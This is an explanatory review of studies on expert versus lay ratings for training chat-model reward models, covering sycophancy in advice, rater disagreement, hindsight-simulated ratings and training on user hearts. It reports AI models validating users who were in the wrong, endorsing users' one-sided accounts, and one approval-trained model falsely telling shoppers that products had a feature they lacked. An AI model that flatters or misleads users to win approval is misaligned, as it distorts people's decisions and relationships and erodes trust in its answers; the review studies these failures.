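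### How well reward models capture writing quality

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), from a group that includes the research team ByteDance Seed, tested existing reward models on WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of creative writing. It contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, all written by language models, in genres such as fiction, poetry and advertising. The researchers tried to remove pairs that a judge could settle by spotting a factual error, bad grammar or a large difference in length.

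The 11 annotators, whom the paper calls experts, were closer to trained annotators than to the published writers in the literary study. They came from a professional annotation service, passed a test in critiquing creative texts and completed eight hours of training. Four rated the English texts and seven the Chinese ones. Their instructions separated polish from originality by giving a well-structured but predictable text a 2 and reserving a 3 for texts with real creativity and style. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

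Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, chose the annotators' preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied greatly by model and genre. RM-Mistral-7B reached 62.6% on the English pairs, clearly better than chance, while AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, scored 46.8%. The paper reports almost identical English results in every genre for AceMath and a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma, so one set may be a copying error. Leaving one of them out raises the average only to 53.5%.

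Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, averaging about 65% across both languages. The 81.8% highlighted in the paper is one model's score on the English pairs. General-purpose chat models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Some of them also reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough.

Given these scores, a developer can't assume that an existing reward model will recognise the qualities that trained annotators look for in creative writing. Reward models might still be able to learn those qualities, because the researchers didn't train the models on the annotators' choices before testing them. Researchers have begun to train reward models on professional writers' edits, which give more detail about what a writer would change than a choice between two texts does.

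## Expert and lay judges on advice and emotional support

People who ask for advice about a quarrel usually hope to hear that they were right. A preference for agreement should therefore affect judgments of advice more than comparisons of two literary imitations, where readers have no such hope. The effect of expertise is also harder to isolate, because the expert judging the answer is usually not involved in the quarrel, unlike the person who asked.

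### Approval from the person seeking advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone (warm or neutral), and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own in a live chat with a validating or disapproving model.

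All participants then rated themselves and the adviser on seven-point scales. The table shows how validation changed the average rating, compared with disapproval.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |
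| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Validating replies made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a validating reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. Yet participants rated the validating adviser higher. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward answers that make people less likely to repair their relationships.

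The preference is modest. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, but the averages and margins of error from the live chat imply that about 59% of the time, someone who talked to the validating model would give a higher quality rating than someone who talked to the disapproving one. That is close to the 58% preference for unwarranted agreement in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and training could amplify it in the same way.

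Participants don't seem to have thought they were rewarding flattery. They often described the validating models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, validation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Participants rated replies higher when they believed a person had written them, but knowing that an AI had written them didn't weaken validation's effect on their judgment. Telling raters to ignore flattery may therefore achieve little if they mistake agreement for fairness.

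The experiments had no neutral condition, and the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people use four versions of an assistant, from objective to strongly sycophantic. This design is better suited to showing how much agreement it takes to win approval.

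### A crowd of strangers

The four imagined disputes came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The voters had sided against the poster in all four. In the first experiment, participants imagined being the poster and rated how much they were in the right. They gave themselves about 3.3 out of 7 after a disapproving reply and about 5.3 after a validating one.

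Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 chat models 2,000 posts from the forum in which the crowd had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time. This selection of posts exaggerates the contrast with the crowd, because any disagreement would look like excessive validation. The crowd could also be wrong or reflect the norms of one community, although the finding held when the researchers used crowdworkers' judgments as the standard. Still, the forum's voters are lay people, and they found fault with these posters.

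Their advantage may have been distance from the dispute. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests that outsiders may be more sensitive to sycophancy than the person being flattered. All of its participants were outsiders, so it leaves that comparison to future work. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) calls AI sycophancy a "private mirror" that reinforces users' views of themselves with no audience to correct them. Any hired rater, expert or not, could serve as that audience.

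However, the forum's voters answered a direct question about who was in the wrong, and they never saw the chatbots' replies. They might have chosen a validating reply if asked which reply was more helpful. A developer could borrow the forum's procedure by having raters decide who was at fault before they read any replies.

### Endorsement that outsiders miss

The lay raters in *What Users Cannot See* were outsiders too, but they often failed to notice when a reply took the user's side. The researchers had a chat model, GPT-5.6, reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It replied to each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. The researchers then measured three kinds of behaviour:

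- **Soothe:** comforting the person, for example by telling someone whose friend cancelled dinner that their disappointment makes sense.
- **Reframe:** offering another way to see the situation, such as that the friend may have been exhausted.
- **Endorse:** adopting or intensifying the person's own account, for example by stating as a fact that the friend doesn't care about them.

Endorsing isn't always a fault, since the friend may have behaved badly. Endorsing was almost unrelated to soothing, so a reply could comfort someone without taking their side. The friend and therapist styles both soothed more than the default style, but the friend style endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist style did the opposite.

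Two annotators from a university's professional counselling programme marked these behaviours in 60 replies. 94 lay people each read one post with its three replies and looked for the same behaviours. About three people rated each reply, and their majority view was taken as the lay judgement. The table compares these lay judgements with the cases on which both annotators agreed. The last column shows how consistent individual lay raters were with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

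| Behaviour | Lay majority found it when both annotators had | Lay majority left it unmarked when both annotators had | Consistency among lay raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 0.29 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 0.27 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 0.08 |

Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 endorsements, even though the researchers had asked them to look for this behaviour. With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so endorsing may be no harder to spot than reframing. The reference labels were also uncertain, because the two annotators agreed only moderately on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. The lay raters' average score agreed with the annotators' average about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, at 0.41, although averaging tends to raise agreement.

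Lay raters found the three styles about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend style averaged 2.87, the therapist style 2.78 and the default 2.73. A reward model trained on these scores would give little advantage to the therapist style, which encouraged people to reconsider their view of events.

But similar scores don't prove that lay raters ignored endorsement. Across all replies, the friend style stated other people's motives or how things would turn out as fact only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist style. If raters had taken a full point off every such reply, the friend style's average would have fallen by only 0.13 points relative to the therapist style's, and its other appealing qualities could have made up the difference. The 13-point gap may have been larger in the 90 replies that lay raters saw, because the researchers included extra replies with very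 high or very low endorsement.

The annotators marked behaviours but didn't rate helpfulness, so they might have noticed the endorsement and still preferred the friend's reply. Two AI graders agreed fairly well with the annotators' average on endorsement, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65. A developer might therefore need experts mainly to define the behaviour and check the graders, and could use a model to count how often the behaviour occurs.

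### Advice that leaves out a warning

Experts may have a clearer advantage when the problem with an answer is what it leaves out. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied advice for people whose partners use technology to monitor, control or harass them. They put survivors' questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier research to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots designed for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee.

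Two of the researchers rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, using about three authoritative sources for each question. Two members of the team had formal training in supporting survivors and worked with them directly. The raters found some fault with 86% of the answers. For example, several answers recommended a virtual private network to people who feared spyware, but such a network hides a user's internet address and does nothing about spyware already on the phone.

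Many of the unsafe answers lacked a warning. An abuser who suddenly loses access to a partner's phone may become more violent or delete evidence, so normally sensible advice can put a survivor in danger. A reader who doesn't know about this risk has no reason to notice that the warning is missing. The houseplant seller reading answer A is in a similar position, because nothing in the answer points to the $3 loss.

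Prakash and colleagues then asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult they would find it. The survivors' ratings didn't differ significantly between the 22 answers that the experts had called perfect and the others. Survivors gave Aimee the best average ratings, although its lead over GPT-4o and Claude was not significant. The experts considered 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the largest share for any system.

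This is weak evidence that survivors can't recognise good advice. They rated how easy the advice would be to follow, and an answer without safety warnings may be easier to follow. The researchers also divided the 22 perfect answers by model before comparing them. Only two came from Aimee, so some comparisons had only six to eight ratings on one side.

The survivors were more discerning in their comments than in their ratings. They mentioned the fear of retaliation or escalation 72 times, one of the risks that experts most often found missing from the answers. One participant wrote that getting a separate phone plan would be difficult while their spouse was paying the bills, and could start an argument. Participants also complained 71 times that answers were too long or overwhelming, so text that looked thorough didn't always impress them. Training a reward model only on their ratings would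 leave out the information in these comments.

Prakash and colleagues believed that only survivors of this kind of abuse could judge whether advice was practical, so they didn't let the experts rate that. For such questions, a developer could have experts check safety and ask survivors which of the safe answers they could use.

### Professionals who preferred the more pleasing model

Experts sometimes prefer an answer even when they notice a fault in it. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors, personal trainers and human resources staff. Each read two posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Every post came with four unlabelled replies: the top-voted comment, another high-scoring comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

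The professionals rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 for effectiveness, clarity, support, personalisation and whether they would seek its advice again. But they also rated it as slightly more sycophantic, meaning that its replies seemed focused on pleasing the person instead of offering objective guidance. Many users also preferred GPT-4o, and publicly asked OpenAI to bring it back after the company launched GPT-5.

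The professionals ranked the two models' replies about equally overall, and GPT-4o's small lead on long-term benefit was not statistically significant. Both models ranked well above the Reddit comments. GPT-4o may also have given better advice despite its more pleasing tone. Nobody followed the advice, so the ratings can't be checked against outcomes. Posts about self-discipline probably also leave less room for harmful validation than posts about disputes, since they seldom invite the adviser to blame someone who isn't there.

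It isn't clear that these raters were experts either. They reported their own occupations on the recruitment site Prolific, and Kumar and colleagues concede that they "may not technically be" experts. A recruitment consultant, for example, gives advice for a living but may know little about self-discipline. Like the forum's lay voters, the professionals preferred the top-voted comment, rating it above the other comment on every measure.

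In the first experiment, the professionals named one thing they would change in each reply. For a second experiment, the researchers had a chat model revise GPT-4o's replies and the top Reddit comments in two ways, once by following these suggestions and once by finding and fixing weaknesses on its own. They recruited 49 people from the same occupations to compare the results.

The suggestions made replies less sycophantic, but the new raters ranked the versions that followed the suggestions below those the model had revised on its own. Length may explain much of this result. Reddit comments averaged about 120 words after the guided revision and 317 after the model's own revision, partly because the researchers had told the model to keep the guided versions close to their original length. Given these results, experts' written criticisms might reduce sycophancy even where their rankings would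 not.

The raters' rankings also depended on the question they were asked. A Reddit comment that the model had revised on its own ranked first for overall effectiveness, but both revisions of GPT-4o's reply ranked above it for long-term benefit. A developer who hires professionals still has to decide which quality to ask them to judge.

Users may not want the more demanding adviser. In a separate survey by Kumar and colleagues, 148 students chose between a structured coach, a friend-like companion and an ordinary chatbot for help with a personal problem, and only a minority preferred the coach. In *What Users Cannot See*, the friend style endorsed people's views more often.

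### Therapists' judgments of therapists

None of the studies above had both experts and lay people rate the quality of the same answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate the same kinds of answers on the same scales. They took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer mental health questions, and paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They didn't mention AI until the rating was over.

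Both the therapists and the members of the public rated the models' answers higher for clarity, relevance, encouragement, respect and overall appeal. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. With only 23 therapists, many of the individual results wouldn't remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, but they all favoured the models. Members of the public who could tell which answer came from a model didn't rate the answers significantly differently from those who couldn't.

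The models' answers were longer and more positive in tone, so the therapists may have preferred them partly for their polish. But the models' answers may also have been better. Wang, Keedy and colleagues acknowledge that answers on a public forum vary in quality and may fall short of professional standards. A good answer from a model could easily be better than a brief one from a therapist.

The therapists also had little opportunity to mark down sycophancy. The researchers had checked every answer beforehand for harmful content, so the raters weren't shown dangerous advice in supportive language. No rating question covered whether an answer had accepted a doubtful account of events. A therapist could honestly give a validating answer top marks for encouragement and respect, and could object to it only in the question about professional acceptability.

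The therapists were much less favourable about using chat models in practice. Only about a quarter would recommend one to patients for general information about mental health, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice people get in therapy. About three-quarters of the public preferred to seek help from a human therapist. These views don't contradict the ratings, because people can like an answer without trusting the service that gave it. But a developer who collected only ratings would have missed the therapists' reservations.

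*Mind Companion* (2026) found a similar preference among 11 mental health professionals, who compared replies from GPT-5.2 with a human therapist's. Across ten pairs, they rated the model's replies 5.30 on average for overall therapeutic quality and the therapist's 3.52. They considered 90% of the model's replies consistent with the principles of acceptance and commitment therapy, the approach under study, but only 38% of the therapist's. A therapist can spread a technique over a whole session, so judging isolated replies may favour the one with the most recognisable technique.

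In all these studies, the professionals judged answers to other people's messages. Their training might help them less with a quarrel of their own. Cheng and colleagues found that validation influenced people largely regardless of their demographics, personality or attitudes to AI, but those traits are a poor guide to whether training in counselling offers protection. The problem rarely arises for hired experts, who usually rate answers to strangers, but it could arise when professionals use a chatbot for their own questions. A therapist's thumbs-up on advice about their own marriage may reflect relief more than expert judgment.

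## Expert ratings checked against outcomes and against other experts

Expert ratings can be an unreliable standard for four different reasons. Suppose a developer hires five accountants to compare the two answers to the houseplant seller:

- They may disagree. Three choose the warning and two choose the encouragement, so the result depends partly on who was available to rate.
- They may agree on something false. All five assume that postage will get cheaper as the business grows, and approve a plan that will keep losing money.
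- They may judge by surface cues, such as a neat table of costs, without checking the sums.
- They may apply a professional standard that doesn't serve the user. All five mark down any plan with an uncertain income, although the seller has savings and knowingly accepts the risk.

Comparing experts with one another reveals only where they disagree. Experts can agree closely and still be wrong, be swayed by polish, or apply an unsuitable standard. For example, the trained writers who came to prefer fine-tuned AI prose agreed with one another more than when they had preferred human prose. Detecting these faults requires checking ratings against later results, testing raters with misleading cues, or asking what the user wants.

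### How often experts agree

The two annotators in *What Users Cannot See* agreed much better on whether a reply soothed the user (kappa 0.80) or reframed the situation (0.69) than on endorsement (0.40), the behaviour closest to sycophancy. The sample was small, so these figures are imprecise, and the plausible range is 0.58 to 0.90 for soothing and 0.04 to 0.64 for endorsement. To recognise endorsement, readers have to work out which parts of the user's story are still in doubt, whereas they can recognise comfort from the wording.

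Larger groups of clinicians also reach only moderate agreement. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious distress. Clinicians gave the same verdict, desirable or undesirable, 71-77% of the time. If they called half of the responses desirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. An uneven split would make it lower, but OpenAI doesn't report the split.

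HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, has physicians decide whether an answer meets specific written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Two physicians judged most cases, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians guessing at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. That gives a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of roughly 0.37.

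Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's estimate that physicians agree with one another, and with an AI grader, 55-75% of the time. That agreement is lower than a 22.5% split rate would suggest, probably because OpenAI's measure gives the rarer "not met" decisions as much weight as the common "met" ones.

Experts in AI research agreed even less about research reports. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared two reports written by an automated research system. Five people judged each of ten pairs. Two people who judged the same pair chose the same report 58% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance, because random choices would usually agree 40% to 60% of the time.

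An AI judge matched individual experts 68% of the time, and Artiles and colleagues conclude that it tracks expert opinion better than a typical expert does. This could happen if, for example, each expert had a 70% chance of choosing the more popular report. Two experts would then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), but a judge that always chose the more popular report would match an individual expert 70% of the time. On that assumption, the AI judge was close to the best possible score for predicting these experts' choices. But nobody checked which reports contained the better research, so predicting the experts' choices isn't evidence of good judgment.

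### Missing information and clinical philosophy

Some of the disagreement in the medical studies seems to be random, and more votes can average that out. Some also seems to come from different views of what a good answer is, which more votes can't resolve.

In HealthBench, few physicians were consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. About 82% of the variation remained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. This may reflect how particular physicians read particular answers, or it may be inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate the two, because no physician judged the same case twice.

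Missing information had a clearer effect on agreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled some prompts according to why the right answer was uncertain. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant facts. When the prompt was adequate but the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Giving experts the relevant facts might therefore increase agreement more than hiring more eminent experts would, although these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

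Disagreements among psychiatrists looked less accidental. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers invented the users' messages, varying their severity and how openly the user described symptoms. The psychiatrists followed the same instructions and scored each response on eight safety and quality factors.

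The psychiatrists often disagreed with one another. The researchers measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or chance. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. On one factor, the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have by chance. They agreed most about responses concerning attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and least about those concerning suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most harm.

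Among the three psychiatrists, some consistently gave higher scores than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach to clinical work. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that none of these approaches supports.

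If the psychiatrists' differences were random, averaging would reduce them, and with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the average of about 16 psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of 0.8. But if the differences come from their clinical philosophies, the average would depend mainly on how many psychiatrists of each kind the developer hired. A firm that recruited mostly from safety-first clinics would train a different reward model from one that recruited elsewhere, even though both could accurately say that experts had rated their data.

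Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common these philosophies are. The intraclass correlation also falls when the responses are similar in quality, as responses from four recent models may have been. The difference from HealthBench may be partly due to the task, since a rater's philosophy can affect a score for overall safety from 1 to 5 more than a decision about whether an answer meets a stated criterion.

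### Research ideas before and after testing

In one study, experts scored ideas for AI research before anyone knew whether they worked, and rated those from a language model above those from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) later had 43 researchers carry out the ideas, randomly assigning each researcher one on a topic the researcher had chosen. Of these ideas, 24 came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 came from human experts.

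The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers then assessed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the work.

| Score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
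|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the experiments, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. On effectiveness, the AI ideas went from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 behind. The human ideas' final lead isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. A reward model trained on expert preferences collected before the experiments would have learned to favour the AI ideas, while one trained on those collected afterwards would have favoured the human ideas or neither.

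The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they saw weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea had excited reviewers partly because it included a planned study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI grader to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judgments. Researchers replaced planned human studies in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas didn't change the overall result.

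The later scores are still expert opinions, and a short paper's presentation can also sway its reviewers. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the result may not apply to other fields. The study also didn't involve flattery, since the proposals weren't addressed to the reviewers. But the experts faced a problem similar to rating advice, because an ambitious proposal can look good until somebody tries it.

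*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' predictions with measured results. Twenty-five specialists in language processing read descriptions of pairs of methods and guessed which method in each pair had performed better on most of a set of published tests. Five specialists judged each of 45 difficult pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

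Individual specialists matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, not far above the 69% or so that five people tossing coins would reach, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Some of the agreement beyond chance probably came from a misleading cue. The specialists were often wrong on pairs in which the more mathematically complex method had performed worse, so complexity may have impressed them much as confident prose impresses a lay rater.

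Experts can misjudge how a tool affects their own work. In 2025, the research organisation METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. In a 2026 follow-up, METR thought that newer tools were probably speeding developers up, but considered its estimates unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. The developers' mistake about their own speed in the original study is still a reason not to treat an expert's satisfaction as a measure of benefit.

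### Ratings collected after the consequences

One way to reduce these errors is to ask for a rating only after the rater knows what happened. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this in which an AI simulates the consequences.

They argue that someone who rates advice right after reading it has to predict what will follow from it, and that the advice can influence that prediction. After reading answer A, the houseplant seller might expect to make $5,000 in the first year and so rate it highly. Training on such ratings rewards a model for raising people's expectations, whether or not those expectations are realistic.

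In RLHS, a simulated user acts on the advice and a separate step works out the result without relying on the chatbot's claims. For example, if the seller sold 1,000 boxes, a rater would see a loss of $3,000 before scoring the advice. The chatbot can still influence what the user decides, but it can't improve its score by making the result sound better than it was.

Liang and colleagues tested the method with chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer needed a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask the chatbot which products had it. The researchers measured the benefit to the customer as follows:

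- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scored -1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8.

One model was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had learned the outcome. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, supplied the ratings and simulated the outcomes. Each task used 10,000 comparisons for training. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but the benefit to customers fell. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two products had an 8K screen when neither did. The model trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the products had one.

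The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two models. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who had bought something could then return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1-5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1-5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
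| Benefit to the customer (-1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before participants knew the outcome, they were almost equally satisfied with both models. A developer who collected ratings at that point would have had no reason to prefer the honest model. Finding out what they had bought was enough to change participants' minds, even without any special knowledge of televisions.

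The effect on general sycophancy was much smaller. On one benchmark's sycophancy measure, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and training on hindsight ratings lowered it to 0.667.

Simulation is cheaper and safer than letting people act on bad advice, but it is only as accurate as the simulator. A shopping simulator can look up whether a television has an 8K screen, but nobody has similar data on what happens after a user confronts their sister. If a simulator wrongly predicts that most confrontations go well, raters will reward advice to confront people. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions with many stages and delayed effects. Waiting for real consequences would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but it might take months, and a good decision can still turn out badly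 by bad luck.

### Scoring raters against results

A developer could also track how often each expert's past judgments turned out to be right and give the most accurate experts more weight. Unlike the agreement checks developers use when hiring raters, this could identify an expert who is right when most of their colleagues are wrong.

Getting enough results is difficult. Si and colleagues paid people $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to carry out the ideas. At an average of 103 hours each, 43 results cost about $114,000, excluding computing. Distinguishing an expert who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing would take roughly 100 results. Several experts can be tested on the same results, but an expert's accuracy in one subject may not predict their accuracy in another.

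Accuracy measured on only a few pairs can easily be misleading. When Wen and colleagues picked the most accurate specialist in each topic, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 60.0%, but they chose and scored the specialists on the same pairs, only about nine per topic. If five people per topic had guessed independently, the luckiest in each topic would have averaged about 69%, so the 60% is no evidence that any of the specialists could predict results.

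Where many results already exist, a developer can train a model on them directly. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods with known results and let it consult older papers. It chose the better method in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, compared with about 50% before fine-tuning. On the 45 pairs that the specialists had judged, it was right 64.4% of the time, beating them by seven pairs. A lead that small could be luck, but the result on the full test set is too large to be luck. The system was only slightly biased towards longer and more complicated ideas.

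This approach requires a measurable result. Published tests provide one for AI methods, and sales records might provide one for business plans. For answers meant to comfort a bereaved person, a developer would have to choose a substitute, such as how the person felt a month later, and to choose it the developer would again have to decide what a good answer is.

### Written criteria and recorded disagreement

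A developer can ask raters whether each answer meets particular criteria instead of asking which answer is better overall. For the houseplant plan, a rater might check whether an answer mentions the $3 loss and whether it advises the seller to fix the price before quitting, and a warm tone alone wouldn't pass either check.

Good criteria may also let experts contribute without rating every answer. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for responses to people showing signs of psychosis. The raters reached substantial agreement, though none of them were clinicians. The researchers also hadn't tested the criteria on messages from real patients.

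*What Users Cannot See* goes further by using two judgements instead of a single score. Annotators first marked whether a behaviour was present, then rated its strength from 1 to 4. If two experts disagree about endorsement in a reply, a developer can see whether one missed it, which calls for better training in what to look for, or both noticed it and judged its strength differently, which does not.

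Experts can still disagree when they have criteria. Physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, and Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists given a detailed eight-factor scale tended to rely on an overall sense of risk instead of judging each factor separately. A list of criteria can also be incomplete. If the accountants forget to include tax, a model can meet every criterion and still give the seller bad advice. Experts also have to spend time writing and updating the list, and any mistake they share will affect every answer.

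When experts still disagree, the developer can keep all of their ratings instead of only the average. Suppose three psychiatrists rate one response 1, 3 and 5 out of 5, and all give another a 3. Both responses average 3, but one psychiatrist thinks the first is very poor. With a reward model that predicts a range of scores, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, the developer could treat the first response more cautiously.

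Exactly two physicians judged 94% of HealthBench cases, so almost every disagreement there is one vote against one. Telling whether one physician made a slip or the profession is divided requires more ratings per answer. Even with 20 ratings, the developer would still have to decide how the model should respond to a suicidal user when psychiatrists disagree.

### Whether expert standards are paternalistic

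Even accurate and consistent experts may not want what the user wants. A seller might understand the $3 loss and decide to spend a year's savings on the business anyway. If accountants mark down every answer that helps with such a plan, the model will learn to override the choices of people who understand the risk. On this view, switching from user approval to expert approval only replaces one group's preferences with another's.

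Some of the evidence on experts supports this objection. Three language models classified HealthBench's criteria and, by majority vote, labelled about 70% as normative rather than factual or procedural. The models agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that physicians are often asked what an answer should do as well as whether it is correct. A cautious clinician might prefer a chatbot that refuses to discuss mental health, but Jafari and colleagues point out that such a refusal can feel dismissive and may leave a person in crisis without help.

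A person who is told about a risk can still decide whether to take it. Answer B tells the seller about the loss and still lets them go ahead. Experts can check whether an answer states the facts and likely consequences correctly, while the user decides which risks are worth taking. Prakash and colleagues divided the work in a similar way when they had experts judge the safety of advice and survivors of abuse judge its practicality.

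Users' later ratings also weaken the objection. Shoppers who used the model trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 before they knew the outcome and 2.65 afterwards, without any expert telling them to change their minds. Marking down the misleading answers would have matched what these users wanted once they knew the facts.

But the researchers had given the shoppers a clear requirement, so nobody disagreed about the goal. The psychiatrists disagreed about goals, and experts can't use their knowledge of the consequences to settle whether keeping a distressed person talking matters more than directing them to a clinic. Users can't always settle such questions in hindsight either. A seller whose risky plan happened to succeed would probably be grateful for the encouragement, even if most people who followed the same advice lost their savings.

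## Training experiments with user, expert and rubric rewards

Testing whether the gap between expert and lay ratings changes a chat model's behavior requires training models on those ratings. Researchers have trained models on users' approval more often than on experts' judgment.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chat model partly on heart reactions and tested it on people using the Meta AI chatbot. They argue that hired raters don't represent users, because the raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, while real users have different goals, circumstances and values. A model trained on the raters' choices therefore learns the researchers' idea of a good answer. The paper calls these raters "expert annotators" but describes them only as people trained on guidelines, so they aren't domain experts.

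Meta AI users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which they do for about one reply in 1,000. The team preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted return visits. New users who gave hearts to a share of first-day replies 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for first-day use, but people who already liked the chatbot may have both given more hearts and been more likely to return.

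The team then trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts from live users. But the model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

Finally, the team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward learned from annotators and 0.3 to a safety reward. Only the weight on hearts differed. The team randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

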